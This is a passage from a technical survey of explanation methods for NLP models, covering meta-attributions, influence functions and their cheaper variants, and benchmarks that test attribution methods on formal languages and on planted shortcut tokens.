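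Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, obtain directions in another way. They begin with any single-word attribution method and ask how much each other word contributes to a given word's score. This generalises the idea behind Integrated Hessians, with one change that prevents the leak. Integrated Hessians varies both words together, while Baniecki and colleagues keep the target word fixed and let only the others come and go. If φᵢ(S) is the score of word i when the input keeps only the words in S, the contribution of j to it is

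φ_{j→i} = Σ_S [φᵢ(S with i and j) − φᵢ(S with i)] / [(n − 1) · C(n − 2, |S|)]

where S runs over the sets that contain neither word. The word's own effect is φᵢ computed with every other word hidden.

The Shapley value of "not" is −0.2 alone and 0.6 next to "bad", so "bad" contributes 0.8 to it. The value of "bad" is −0.8 alone and 0 next to "not", so "not" also contributes 0.8. "Bad" disappeared from the heat map because its main effect of −0.8 and the contribution of +0.8 from "not" add up to zero. These two contributions sum to 1.6, and Baniecki and colleagues prove that with Shapley values this sum always equals the second-order Shapley-Taylor score. They prove a similar link between Integrated Gradients and Sum of Powers, an interaction method from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn.

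With Shapley values, the influence of one word on another always equals the influence in the other direction, but with Integrated Gradients the two can differ. For the function x₁ + x₁x₂², Integrated Gradients assigns one third of the interaction to the influence of x₂ on x₁ and two thirds to the influence of x₁ on x₂. The exponent causes this difference, even though x₂² equals x₂ when a word is either present (1) or absent (0). An arrow between two words may therefore reflect how the function behaves between real inputs more than any grammatical relation.

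The approach also has the same faults as the attribution method it is applied to. With gradient times input, each of the two words contributes the full 1.6 to the other's score, so the interaction is still counted twice. The main practical advantage of the approach is that it works with attribution methods designed for transformers, which have no interaction version of their own, as long as they can run on inputs with masked words. Baniecki and colleagues assume a fixed baseline for the masked words in their proofs and leave other ways of removing words to future work.

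## How influence functions trace a prediction to training examples and their words

An interaction score can show that a model gives "not bad" an extra 1.6, but not which training reviews caused this. Deleting a review, retraining the model and comparing the two predictions would measure that review's effect directly, but this takes a full training run for every review. Influence functions instead estimate the change in the prediction from derivatives of the existing model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets. Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

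### From one training example to one prediction

Let z₁ to zₙ be the training examples, each an input with its label, and let θ stand for the model's parameters. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that θ̂(ε) minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model. Setting it to −1/n removes z, because z has weight 1/n in the average.

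At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Both sides can be differentiated with respect to ε. At ε = 0 this gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

where H is the parameter Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last step applies the chain rule. Let z′ be a test input paired with the label that the model predicted. Its loss changes at the rate ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ dθ̂/dε. Han and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a positive score marks a training example that supports the prediction:

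I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z should then raise the loss on z′ by about I(z, z′)/n. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so papers that use different conventions can report opposite signs for the same effect.

Koh and Liang work out the formula for logistic regression, which shows what makes a score large. With labels y and y′ equal to +1 or −1, and σ the logistic function, it becomes

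I(z, z′) = y y′ · σ(−y θ·x) · σ(−y′ θ·x′) · x′ᵀ H⁻¹ x

The product y y′ is positive when the two labels match. The factor σ(−y θ·x) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for the training example, so badly fitted examples have more influence. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are. If x counts words, this factor is large when the texts share words, especially words that few other training examples contain. The same formula holds for a neural classifier if only its last layer is allowed to vary, with x replaced by the features that the earlier layers compute.

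### Three points and a slope

A model with one parameter shows how good the estimate is. It predicts y = wx, with loss ½(y − wx)², and its training points (x, y) are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). The best slope is

w = (1 + 4 + 3) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 1.333

At this slope the third point has a gradient of −(3 − 1.333) = −1.667. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 6/3 = 2. Upweighting the third point therefore moves the slope at a rate of 1.667/2 = 0.833, and removing it should change the slope by −0.833/3 = −0.278. Refitting the line to the other two points gives a slope of 1, a change of −0.333.

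The estimate is too small because it removes the third point's gradient but keeps its contribution to the Hessian. The x² values sum to 6 over all three points but only 5 over the two that remain, so the estimate divides 1.667 by 6 and gives 0.278, while dividing by 5 gives the correct 0.333. In the derivation, the third point's contribution is the term ε ∇²L(z, θ̂) · dθ̂/dε, which is zero at ε = 0 but not at ε = −1/3. Restoring this term changes the Hessian from 2 to 2 − 1/3 = 5/3 and gives the correct answer, because the third and higher derivatives of a squared loss are zero.

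One example among 10,000 usually supplies a negligible share of the curvature, but rare words are an exception. If a word occurs in only one training review, that review supplies all of the data's curvature for the word's weight, and the influence estimate can be far too small.

Approximating the test loss adds a second error. For the test point (1, 2), the gradient is −0.667 and the third training point's influence is (−0.667)(−1.667)/2 = 0.556. Removing that training point should raise the test loss by 0.556/3 = 0.185, but the loss actually rises by 0.278, from 0.222 to 0.5. Part of the gap comes from the error in the predicted slope. The rest comes from treating the test loss as linear in the slope, since the predicted slope of 1.056 would raise the loss by 0.224, not 0.185.

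### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, that it is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), and that training has reached that point. Neural networks usually violate the last two assumptions and sometimes the first. Koh and Liang used a hinge loss that violates the first because it consists of straight pieces, like the ReLU networks on which Integrated Hessians fails. They computed the scores on a smooth approximation of the loss, which is also how the problem is solved for Integrated Hessians.

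When the loss is not convex, some directions in parameter space can have negative curvature. A curvature of −0.005 inverts to −200, and the formula then implies that giving an example more weight would raise the loss on that same example. A poorly determined direction, with almost no curvature, can also dominate the score, because a curvature of 0.001 inverts to 1,000.

The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. With λ = 0.01, the curvature of −0.005 becomes +0.005 and inverts to 200, while the curvature of 0.001 becomes 0.011 and inverts to 91. Koh and Liang used this value on a small convolutional network that had not converged, and their estimates correlated at 0.86 with the effects of retraining. Han and colleagues also add damping for BERT, and note that stopping training early may only shift all the scores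 by a constant, which would leave the ranking of examples unchanged.

Damping also changes what the score means. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaces H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature. The resulting score estimates how the current model would respond to a little more training on z, with penalties for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving its parameters. This response is well defined for any trained network, but it is not the effect of training a new network without z.

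The effect of leaving out one example may be the wrong thing to estimate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that this effect varies with the randomness of training and can miss the effects of groups. Group effects matter for artifacts because a model trained without one of the MNLI pairs that support the overlap rule can still learn the rule from more than 2,000 others, so each pair can have a small score even if the whole group has a large effect.

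Even a well-behaved Hessian is too large to write down. For BERT it would take about 12 petabytes, according to Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. Researchers therefore compute the product H⁻¹∇L(z′) directly, once for each test input, and then multiply it by every training gradient. A common algorithm, LiSSA, starts with r₀ = v and repeats

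rⱼ = v + (I − H) rⱼ₋₁

If v = 1 and the curvature is 0.5, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 1/0.5 = 2. Each step can use the curvature of a few sampled examples. The series diverges if the curvature is too large, so the loss may need rescaling first.

Grosse and colleagues use EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the curvature along each direction these matrices define. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two matrices have two million in total.

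### Cheaper relatives

Several methods simplify the formula or drop the Hessian. Suppose a linear sentiment model with squared loss has one weight for "film" and one for "dreadful". Half of the training reviews contain only "film", one in twenty contains only "dreadful", and the rest contain neither. The curvature is then 0.5 for the "film" weight and 0.05 for the "dreadful" weight. A test review with both words has the gradient (−1, −1). One training review with "film" has the gradient (−2, 0), and another with "dreadful" has (0, −1).

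| Method | Formula | "film" review | "dreadful" review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) | 4 | 20 |
| Gradient dot product | ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z) | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient cosine | cos(∇L(z′), ∇L(z)) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| RelatIF | cos(H^(−1/2) ∇L(z′), H^(−1/2) ∇L(z)) | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The dot product ranks the "film" review higher because its gradient is longer. The influence function ranks the "dreadful" review higher because few other reviews constrain that word's weight. Gradient cosine ignores length and cannot rank one above the other. RelatIF also ignores length but keeps the Hessian, which prevents a few badly fitted examples from appearing at the top of every list. Recent work on language models often normalises scores too. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how models learn grammar, divides EK-FAC scores by the norm of the training gradient.

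TracIn follows the course of training instead of perturbing its end point. A step of gradient descent on z, with learning rate η, changes the parameters by −η∇L(z) and lowers the loss on z′ by about η∇L(z) · ∇L(z′). TracIn adds up this quantity over saved versions of the model, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

TracIn needs neither a Hessian nor a model trained to a minimum of the loss. But the early checkpoints it uses can differ greatly from the final model, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, question whether it is faithful to the model that made the prediction. Their variant, TracInF, sums over slightly perturbed copies of the final model instead.

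Representer points apply to the last layer. If training minimises the average loss plus λ times the squared weights, then at the optimum the weights are a sum of the training examples' feature vectors. The output for a test input with features f′ is therefore

Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢ · f′, where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂L(zᵢ)/∂φᵢ

and φᵢ is the model's output for example i. Each term is one example's share of the output. The decomposition is exact, but only for a regularised last layer trained to its optimum, and it takes the features as given. It does not show which examples shaped the features themselves.

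The simplest methods rank training examples by how close their features are to the test input's, using the dot product f · f′, the cosine, or the negative squared distance −‖f − f′‖². Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn that similarity may not reflect influence, since an example can resemble the test input without having changed the model.

They also compared the rankings on SST-2 and MNLI, using a BERT classifier. Dropping the Hessian changed the order little, so influence functions agreed with gradient dot products and RelatIF agreed with gradient cosine. Similarity rankings correlated only modestly with the gradient-based ones. Grosse and colleagues found that the Hessian mattered more. Both LiSSA and EK-FAC matched their target quantity better than gradient dot products did, in small networks and in a language model with 810 million parameters. For the language model, the sequences EK-FAC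 ranked highest clearly shared tokens with the query, while the top sequences by dot product had no noticeable relation to it.

The two results are compatible, because dropping the Hessian may be harmless in the setting Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested but not in general. They computed influence only for the last layer or the top five layers of a classifier, and agreement between two rankings does not show that either is correct.

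### From examples to words

A ranked list leaves the reader to guess which part of each training example mattered. Koh and Liang address this by differentiating the influence score with respect to the training input x:

∇ₓ I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇_θ L(z)

They tried this on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed most children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its weights did little to explain these errors, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking children. For one misjudged child, the four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The gradient showed that the "child" feature contributed much of this influence.

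For text, x is a word's embedding, and the gradient works like a saliency map over the training example. Training-feature attribution uses this idea, then collects the highlighted words across many influential examples. The gradient covers only very small changes to an embedding, but Koh and Liang note that it is also easy to measure the effect of replacing a whole word, by taking the difference in influence between the original and edited examples.

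Zhang and colleagues do this with masks. Write z₋ for the training example with a span of words masked. Their first score is

IF+ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z) − ∇L(z₋)]

which equals I(z, z′) − I(z₋, z′), the influence that the example loses when the span disappears. Their second score also masks a span in the test input, giving z′₋:

IF++ = [∇L(z′₋) − ∇L(z′)]ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z) − ∇L(z₋)]

This measures how the importance of the test span would change if training shifted from the original example to the masked one. TracIn+ and TracIn++ replace the inverse Hessian with a sum over three perturbed copies of the final model.

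The signs of these scores are easy to misread. For example, a model trained with squared loss has a single weight, −0.8, for the word "bad", and the curvature of its loss is 0.5. A training review and a test review each contain only the word "bad" and have a target of −1. The gradient is 0.2 for each review and falls to 0 when "bad" is masked. IF+ is 0.2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.08, but IF++ is −0.2 × 2 × 0.2 = −0.08, even though the training word supports the prediction in both cases.

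Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on MAMS and Sentihood, two datasets of reviews in which one sentence can contain several opinions. The model, RoBERTa-large, judges one aspect at a time, such as "service", so the relevant test span is known in advance. A question-answering model marked most of the spans. The table gives the percentage of the ten top-ranked training examples that shared the test input's label, averaged over 200 test inputs per dataset.

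| Method | MAMS | Sentihood |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 21.6 | 53.0 |
| IF+ | 25.7 | 41.9 |
| IF++ | 65.4 | 62.0 |
| TracInF | 38.2 | 55.9 |
| TracIn+ | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| TracIn++ | 78.0 | 66.7 |

Matching a training span to a test span helped a great deal, but selecting only the training span did not help consistently. The TracIn+ results are so far below chance that they may reflect the reversed sign. If the ranking put the lowest scores first, it would return supporting examples for TracIn++ and opposing ones for TracIn+.

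Label agreement is a weak test because an example with the opposite label can also have a strong influence. Zhang and colleagues' other main measure, the similarity between the two spans' embeddings, also favoured IF++ and TracIn++, but it too measures only how relevant the examples look, not whether they influenced the prediction. Their retraining results were inconclusive. In a separate test of faithfulness, TracIn++ and IF++ had similar average correlations with a reference ranking, about 0.60 and 0.59, and TracIn++ varied less between runs. However, the reference was a version of TracIn++, which gives that method an advantage.

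*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies the same kind of subtraction to worked solutions in language models' training data. It deletes one sentence from a solution and measures how the solution's influence changes.

### Influence on a saliency score

The chain rule works for any differentiable function of the parameters, not only for the test loss. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, use it to ask which training examples made a model attend to a particular test word. They first compute the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to that word's embedding, w(e), and use it as a saliency score. The influence of z on that score is

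−∇_θ w(e)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The minus sign remains because the score is a quantity to explain, not a loss. To find the responsible word in a training example, Meng and colleagues replace each word with an "unknown" token and measure how the influence changes.

Meng and colleagues tested a sentence that begins "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" and then recommends low expectations. The model classified it as positive, with "best" as the most salient word. The training examples most responsible for this included "another best of the year selection", in which "best" is praise. These examples explain the error better than a heat map could, because they show where the model learned to treat "best" as positive. Meng and colleagues also edited training words that the method selected and retrained BERT on the edited examples. Editing one example per test review cut accuracy on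 IMDB film reviews from 93.2% to 68.1%.

A saliency score still mixes main effects with interactions. In the toy model, training reviews can affect the saliency of "bad" through the weight for "bad" or the weight for the pair, and the influence score adds the two effects.

### Influence between labels and between tokens

Some tasks have a label for every word. In named entity recognition, for example, a model marks each word as part of a person, place or organisation, or as none of these. Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, define the influence of one labelled segment on another. Let C be the loss for a segment's labels given the input and all the other labels. The influence of a training segment s on a test segment s′ is, in the sign convention used here,

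∇C(s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇C(s)

This corresponds to removing the training segment's labels while leaving its words in place. For a linear model trained on 1,000 examples, the estimates correlated at 0.89 with the results of retraining. However, Jain and colleagues drop the Hessian and use only the last layer for their larger models, so this correlation does not validate the version they apply in practice.

They tested that version by planting an artificial token in news stories so that the model learned to label the following word as a person. For every affected test word, the most influential training token was next to a planted one. Influence scores for whole examples ranked an example with the planted token first only 26.3% of the time. A simple search for similar token features also found the planted tokens, so the advantage came largely from examining single words.

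A naturally occurring error gave a similar result. Annotators of medical abstracts had sometimes included the dose when marking a treatment and sometimes left it out. Jain and colleagues checked whether the top supporting and top opposing training examples revealed this inconsistency. With segment influence, they did for 97.9% of the affected test words, compared with 35.4% for whole-example influence. But whole-example influence did almost as well as segment influence when the researchers mislabelled football clubs as places, and simpler measures such as the training loss did slightly better than segment influence for random labelling errors.

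Language models trained to predict the next token allow another decomposition. The gradient of a training sequence is a sum of contributions from its token positions, g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T, so Grosse and colleagues give position t the score

∇L(z′)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g_t

These scores add up to the influence of the whole sequence and can be shown as a heat map, but Grosse and colleagues warn against reading them as the effect of single words. The score at one position depends on all the earlier tokens and on the predictions that follow. If the model gathers information at a full stop, the influence may be assigned to the full stop. The heat map is also offset by one token, so when learning to predict "George" matters, it highlights the preceding word, "President". Grosse and colleagues could learn little from whether a token's score was positive or negative. They also found that sequences whose influence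 came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant, and they could not tell whether this was an error or a real effect.

Erasing a token comes closer to answering the question readers usually have. Grosse and colleagues erase a token as a prediction target by removing its term from the loss, and as an input by setting its embedding to zero, though they find zeroing the embedding unsatisfying. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the model and measuring whether the losses on two tokens rise and fall together. This gives each pair of a training token and a query token a score with a clear sign. In one example, the method linked "service" in the training text to "services" and "serving" in the query.

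*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the generated text to update the model in two opposite directions, then measures how much each training token's probability differs between the two resulting models. The method takes the absolute values of these differences, so it shows which parts of a training text are connected to the output but not whether the text made the output more likely.

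### Why a span link is not a word interaction

IF++ resembles an interaction score, and the algebra partly justifies the comparison. Multiplying out its formula gives

IF++ = −[I(z, z′) − I(z₋, z′) − I(z, z′₋) + I(z₋, z′₋)]

The bracket is a second difference like the one for "not bad", but one of its two spans is in a training example and the other is in the test input. The score therefore measures whether the training span affected the model's use of the test span, not whether two words of the test input affect the output together. For example, the one-word model above has an IF++ score of −0.08, even though a model with a single word has no word interactions.

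Evidence about interactions has to come from what the influential examples have in common. Suppose one of the model's features detects whether a hypothesis repeats the words of its premise. Two pairs with this property are then similar in the model's features, even if they share no words with each other. By the last-layer formula, the influence of one pair on the other is positive if their labels match and negative if they differ.

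The HANS pair about the manager and the secretary fits this account. Its top supporting example has a hypothesis identical to the premise. One of the most strongly opposing examples has the premise "H'm, yes, that might be, said John" and the hypothesis "Yes, that might be the case, said John". These sentences overlap almost as much, but annotators labelled the pair as non-entailment. No single word connects these examples to the test pair, so a feature that compares the premise with the hypothesis is a plausible explanation.

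This evidence is indirect. Supporting examples usually have the predicted label, and entailment pairs in MNLI tend to have high overlap, so the supporting examples for an entailment prediction would show some overlap even if the model did not use it. A fair comparison would use random training examples with the same label. The evidence is weaker for phrases than for overlap, because a model that only adds separate weights for "not" and "bad" could still rank training reviews with "not bad" highly, since they contain both words.

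Other shared properties can also mislead. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without sentences that show a chosen property, such as the grammar of "himself" and "herself". They kept test cases that only the model trained on the full corpus got right and checked whether influence scores led back to the removed sentences. To isolate the property, one version of the test subtracts the influence on an incorrect sentence ("The boy hurt herself") from the influence on the correct one. The influential examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property.

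A more direct approach would be to apply the chain rule to an interaction score instead of Meng and colleagues' saliency score. This would work because an interaction score is a combination of model outputs, so it is a differentiable function of the parameters. In the toy model, the resulting influence scores would rank training reviews by their effect on the pair's weight alone, without the main effect of "bad". None of the word-level methods described here computes these scores.

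## Tests on models with known rules or planted shortcuts

A score can be computed correctly and still describe a trained network's behavior poorly. Checking the score requires knowing the rule the network follows, which nobody knows for a model trained on real film reviews. Researchers therefore choose a rule, generate data that obey it, and train a model until it follows the rule. An explanation is correct only if it points to the features in that rule. Jumelet and Zuidema call such a model a grey box because its builders know which cues it must use but not how it computes with them.

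The marking is only as reliable as the evidence that the model learned the chosen rule rather than another rule that gives the same labels. Studies differ a lot in how strong this evidence is.

### Twenty known interactions

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on a simulated regression task. Each input has ten independent, normally distributed features. The label is a weighted sum of interactions, such as products, between 20 pairs of features drawn at random from the 45 possible pairs. A three-layer network learned to predict the label with a correlation above 0.99.

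Janizek and colleagues graded the methods with an adapted version of the remove-and-retrain test. The original test removes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. Accuracy falls quickly if the method ranks the important features first. Removing features doesn't work for testing interactions, because it also removes the features' main effects. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, only x₃ and x₄ interact, but removing x₁ and x₂ does more damage. Janizek and colleagues therefore kept all the features and multiplied the top-ranked interaction's term in the label by random noise.

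For all five types of interaction tested, Integrated Hessians raised the error faster than contextual decomposition, the plain input Hessian and a method that derives interactions from the network's first-layer weights. A sampled version of the Shapley interaction index did equally well, according to the appendix, although the main text's conclusion is that Integrated Hessians outperformed all existing methods.

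A second test directly compared each method's scores with the true interactions, using five features and ten interactions of different sizes. When the interactions were products, the rank correlation within single inputs was 0.991 for Integrated Hessians and 0.992 for the Shapley interaction index. When the interactions were maxima and minima, the correlations fell to 0.313 and 0.271, respectively.

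The answer key may explain part of this fall. For example, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zeros, the term max(x₁, x₂) has a value of 2, but its second difference is 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1, because a maximum contains main effects as well as an interaction. If the key records the value of the whole term, an exact interaction score counts as wrong. Products avoid this problem because a product is zero whenever either factor is zero.

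The answer key also describes the formula behind the labels, which the network only approximates. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measured the effect of this mismatch on tabular data. Oh's method found every interaction and no false ones when applied to the true formulas. When it was applied to models fitted to data from those formulas, its precision was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for established interaction indices. Some of the interactions counted as false may be ones the fitted models had learned.

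Oh also shows that a correct score may not identify the model's rule. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is on. If both are on in the input and off in the baseline, the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Now suppose the model outputs 1 only if both features are on. If only the first is on in the input and only the second is on in the baseline, the second difference is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. The pair gets the same score even though the features are substitutes under the first rule and depend on each other under the second.

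### Matching symbols and brackets

Jumelet and Zuidema moved closer to natural language by using formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact grammar. They trained small LSTMs to tell well-formed strings from copies with one symbol changed, until the networks were 100% accurate on both training and test strings. They argue that a network must learn the grammar to score perfectly, because any simpler pattern would fail on some strings.

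The simplest language has an identity rule, under which the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random. For example, "aabcb" is well-formed and "cabcb" is not. This is a miniature version of lexical overlap, since the label depends on whether two positions match, not on which symbol they contain. In another language, two types of bracket must nest correctly, so "([])" is well-formed and "([]]" is not. Each bracket should interact most strongly with its partner.

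Their measure is the average relative rank. For each token, they rank its interactions with the N tokens of the string from 0 (lowest) to N − 1 (highest), divide the rank of the true partner by N − 1, and average the results over all tokens. Suppose that in "([])" the true partner ranks highest for two of the brackets and second highest for the other two. The average relative rank is then (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.83. A perfect method gets 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

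On the identity rule, the choice of baseline affected scores more than the choice of method. No method that needs a baseline scored above 0.83 with zeros as the baseline. With well-formed strings as baselines, group ablation, both Shapley indices and Integrated Hessians reached 1.00, while Archipelago scored 0.24. With corrupted strings, Archipelago rose to 1.00 and Integrated Hessians fell to 0.31.

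Archipelago's results follow from how it inserts a pair into the baseline. If the baseline already begins with two matching symbols, inserting another matching pair changes nothing, but if the first two symbols differ, the insertion fixes the mismatch.

The bracket language separated the methods more clearly.

| Method | Zeros | Bracket types swapped | Sampled well-formed strings | Conditional baseline |
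|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | not tested |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | not tested |

Archipelago's best result, 0.554, came from corrupted strings. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to recover the correct interactions. That conclusion matches the results on brackets but not on the identity rule, where each method had a perfect score with one baseline.

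The swapped baseline turns each round bracket into a square one and vice versa. To see why it works, suppose a well-formed string scores 1 and any other string scores 0. Swapping both outer brackets of "([])" gives "[[]]", which is still well-formed, but swapping only one of them breaks the string. The second difference for the outer pair is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. This baseline requires knowing the grammar in advance, and it has no obvious equivalent for English.

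The same arithmetic makes group ablation's perfect score puzzling. Swapping both outer brackets leaves the output at 1, so the printed formula gives the true pair a score of 0. Swapping "(" and the neighbouring "[" produces "[(])", which is not well-formed, so this false pair scores 1, and the formula should rank the true partner last. The published score presumably comes from code that reverses the sign or otherwise departs from the formula.

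The methods ranked similarly on a third language, made of palindromes. The Shapley interaction index reached 1.000 with well-formed strings as baselines, while Integrated Hessians reached at most 0.693. Integrated Hessians led in the regression test but not on symbols, probably because the regression features could take any value. Every point between the baseline and the input was therefore a normal input, whereas points between two brackets or two words correspond to no real input.

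### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. Nobody knows the rule RoBERTa follows, so they used grammatical dependencies as a stand-in. A parser linked each word to the word it depends on, such as "the" to "sugar" in "I mixed the sugar into the butter", and they checked whether the model's strongest interactions were between linked words.

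Group ablation with a padding token as the baseline had the best average relative rank, 0.757. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.746 with zeros, which had been its worst baseline on brackets. Group ablation with all the missing words sampled jointly from a corpus scored 0.491 here, about chance, after scoring 0.938 on brackets. Integrated Hessians scored 0.577.

Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations. Results on small artificial tasks may not predict results on large language models, or RoBERTa may use these grammatical links less than expected. The experiment cannot show which is right, because a low score could result from a poor method or a poor answer key. For the best method, agreement with the parser correlated only weakly with RoBERTa's acceptability prediction (0.14), which suggests that the answer key reflects a small part of what RoBERTa does.

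Results from small tasks will probably not carry over neatly to large models. The small networks learned a single rule from scratch, while RoBERTa had already learned a great deal about English before fine-tuning, and a sentence can be unacceptable for many reasons. What counts as a neutral input also depends on the model. A zero vector had little meaning as an input to the bracket network but seems to work as a fairly neutral word in RoBERTa's embedding space. Someone who chose a method and baseline from the bracket results would therefore have chosen badly for RoBERTa.

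### Planted shortcuts in text

Another approach keeps the real task and adds a rule to it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, took two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and enlarged each by 20% with altered examples. These contained invented tokens that determined the label, regardless of the rest of the text. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

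- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The last two are word interactions, since no single token predicts the label. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens from these rules into ordinary examples without changing the labels, to stop the models from treating any unfamiliar token as a signal.

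They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test examples labelled by the shortcut, models trained with it were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. Accuracy on ordinary test examples barely changed. This is stronger evidence than most studies have, because it shows that the models use the shortcut and that nothing else in those examples would have been enough to predict the label.

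The table shows the precision of four saliency methods on SST-2, meaning the share of planted tokens ranked at the top (in the first two places for two-word shortcuts). Gradient size is the length of the gradient vector, so it has no sign. LIME repeatedly deletes or masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
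|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM on two-word shortcuts, and a perfect result on single tokens did not guarantee a good one on pairs. Small changes to how a method was applied also had large effects. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length cut precision to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the average, had found single planted tokens only 12–13% of the time. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, using a padding token instead of the mask token as the baseline cut precision on ordered pairs from 0.71 to 0.14.

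A method can score perfectly on this test without showing how the tokens interact. When tokens are scored by gradient size, the heat map for an ordered pair highlights the same two tokens in either order, although the two orders have opposite labels. It also doesn't show that each token is useless without the other. A developer would learn which tokens matter but would have to work out the rule by experiment. Bastings and colleagues leave methods designed for interactions to future work, so they don't test interaction scores on this data, although it is suited to such a test.

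Their shortcuts are also unusually easy to learn, because the tokens occur nowhere else in the language and the rule has no exceptions. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural shortcut in film reviews. They changed actors' names in about 0.3% of the training data so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. GPT-2 still learned the association. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name of the "bad" actor. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every review whose actor was associated with the wrong label. At lower frequencies, names that matched their usual label only 80% of the time still lowered its accuracy by 4 percentage points.

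To test detection, Eshuijs and colleagues compared the saliency of the "bad" actor's name with that of a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. Their own method, which traces the label signal in certain attention heads back to words, did about as well as LIME by one measure and better by another. Switching off those heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6, so the heads carry much of the shortcut. However, an actor's name can act as a shortcut without a second word. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that when a model combines words properly, their method could misleadingly highlight a full stop. Token-level influence scores can mislead in the same way.

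### Shortcuts nobody has named

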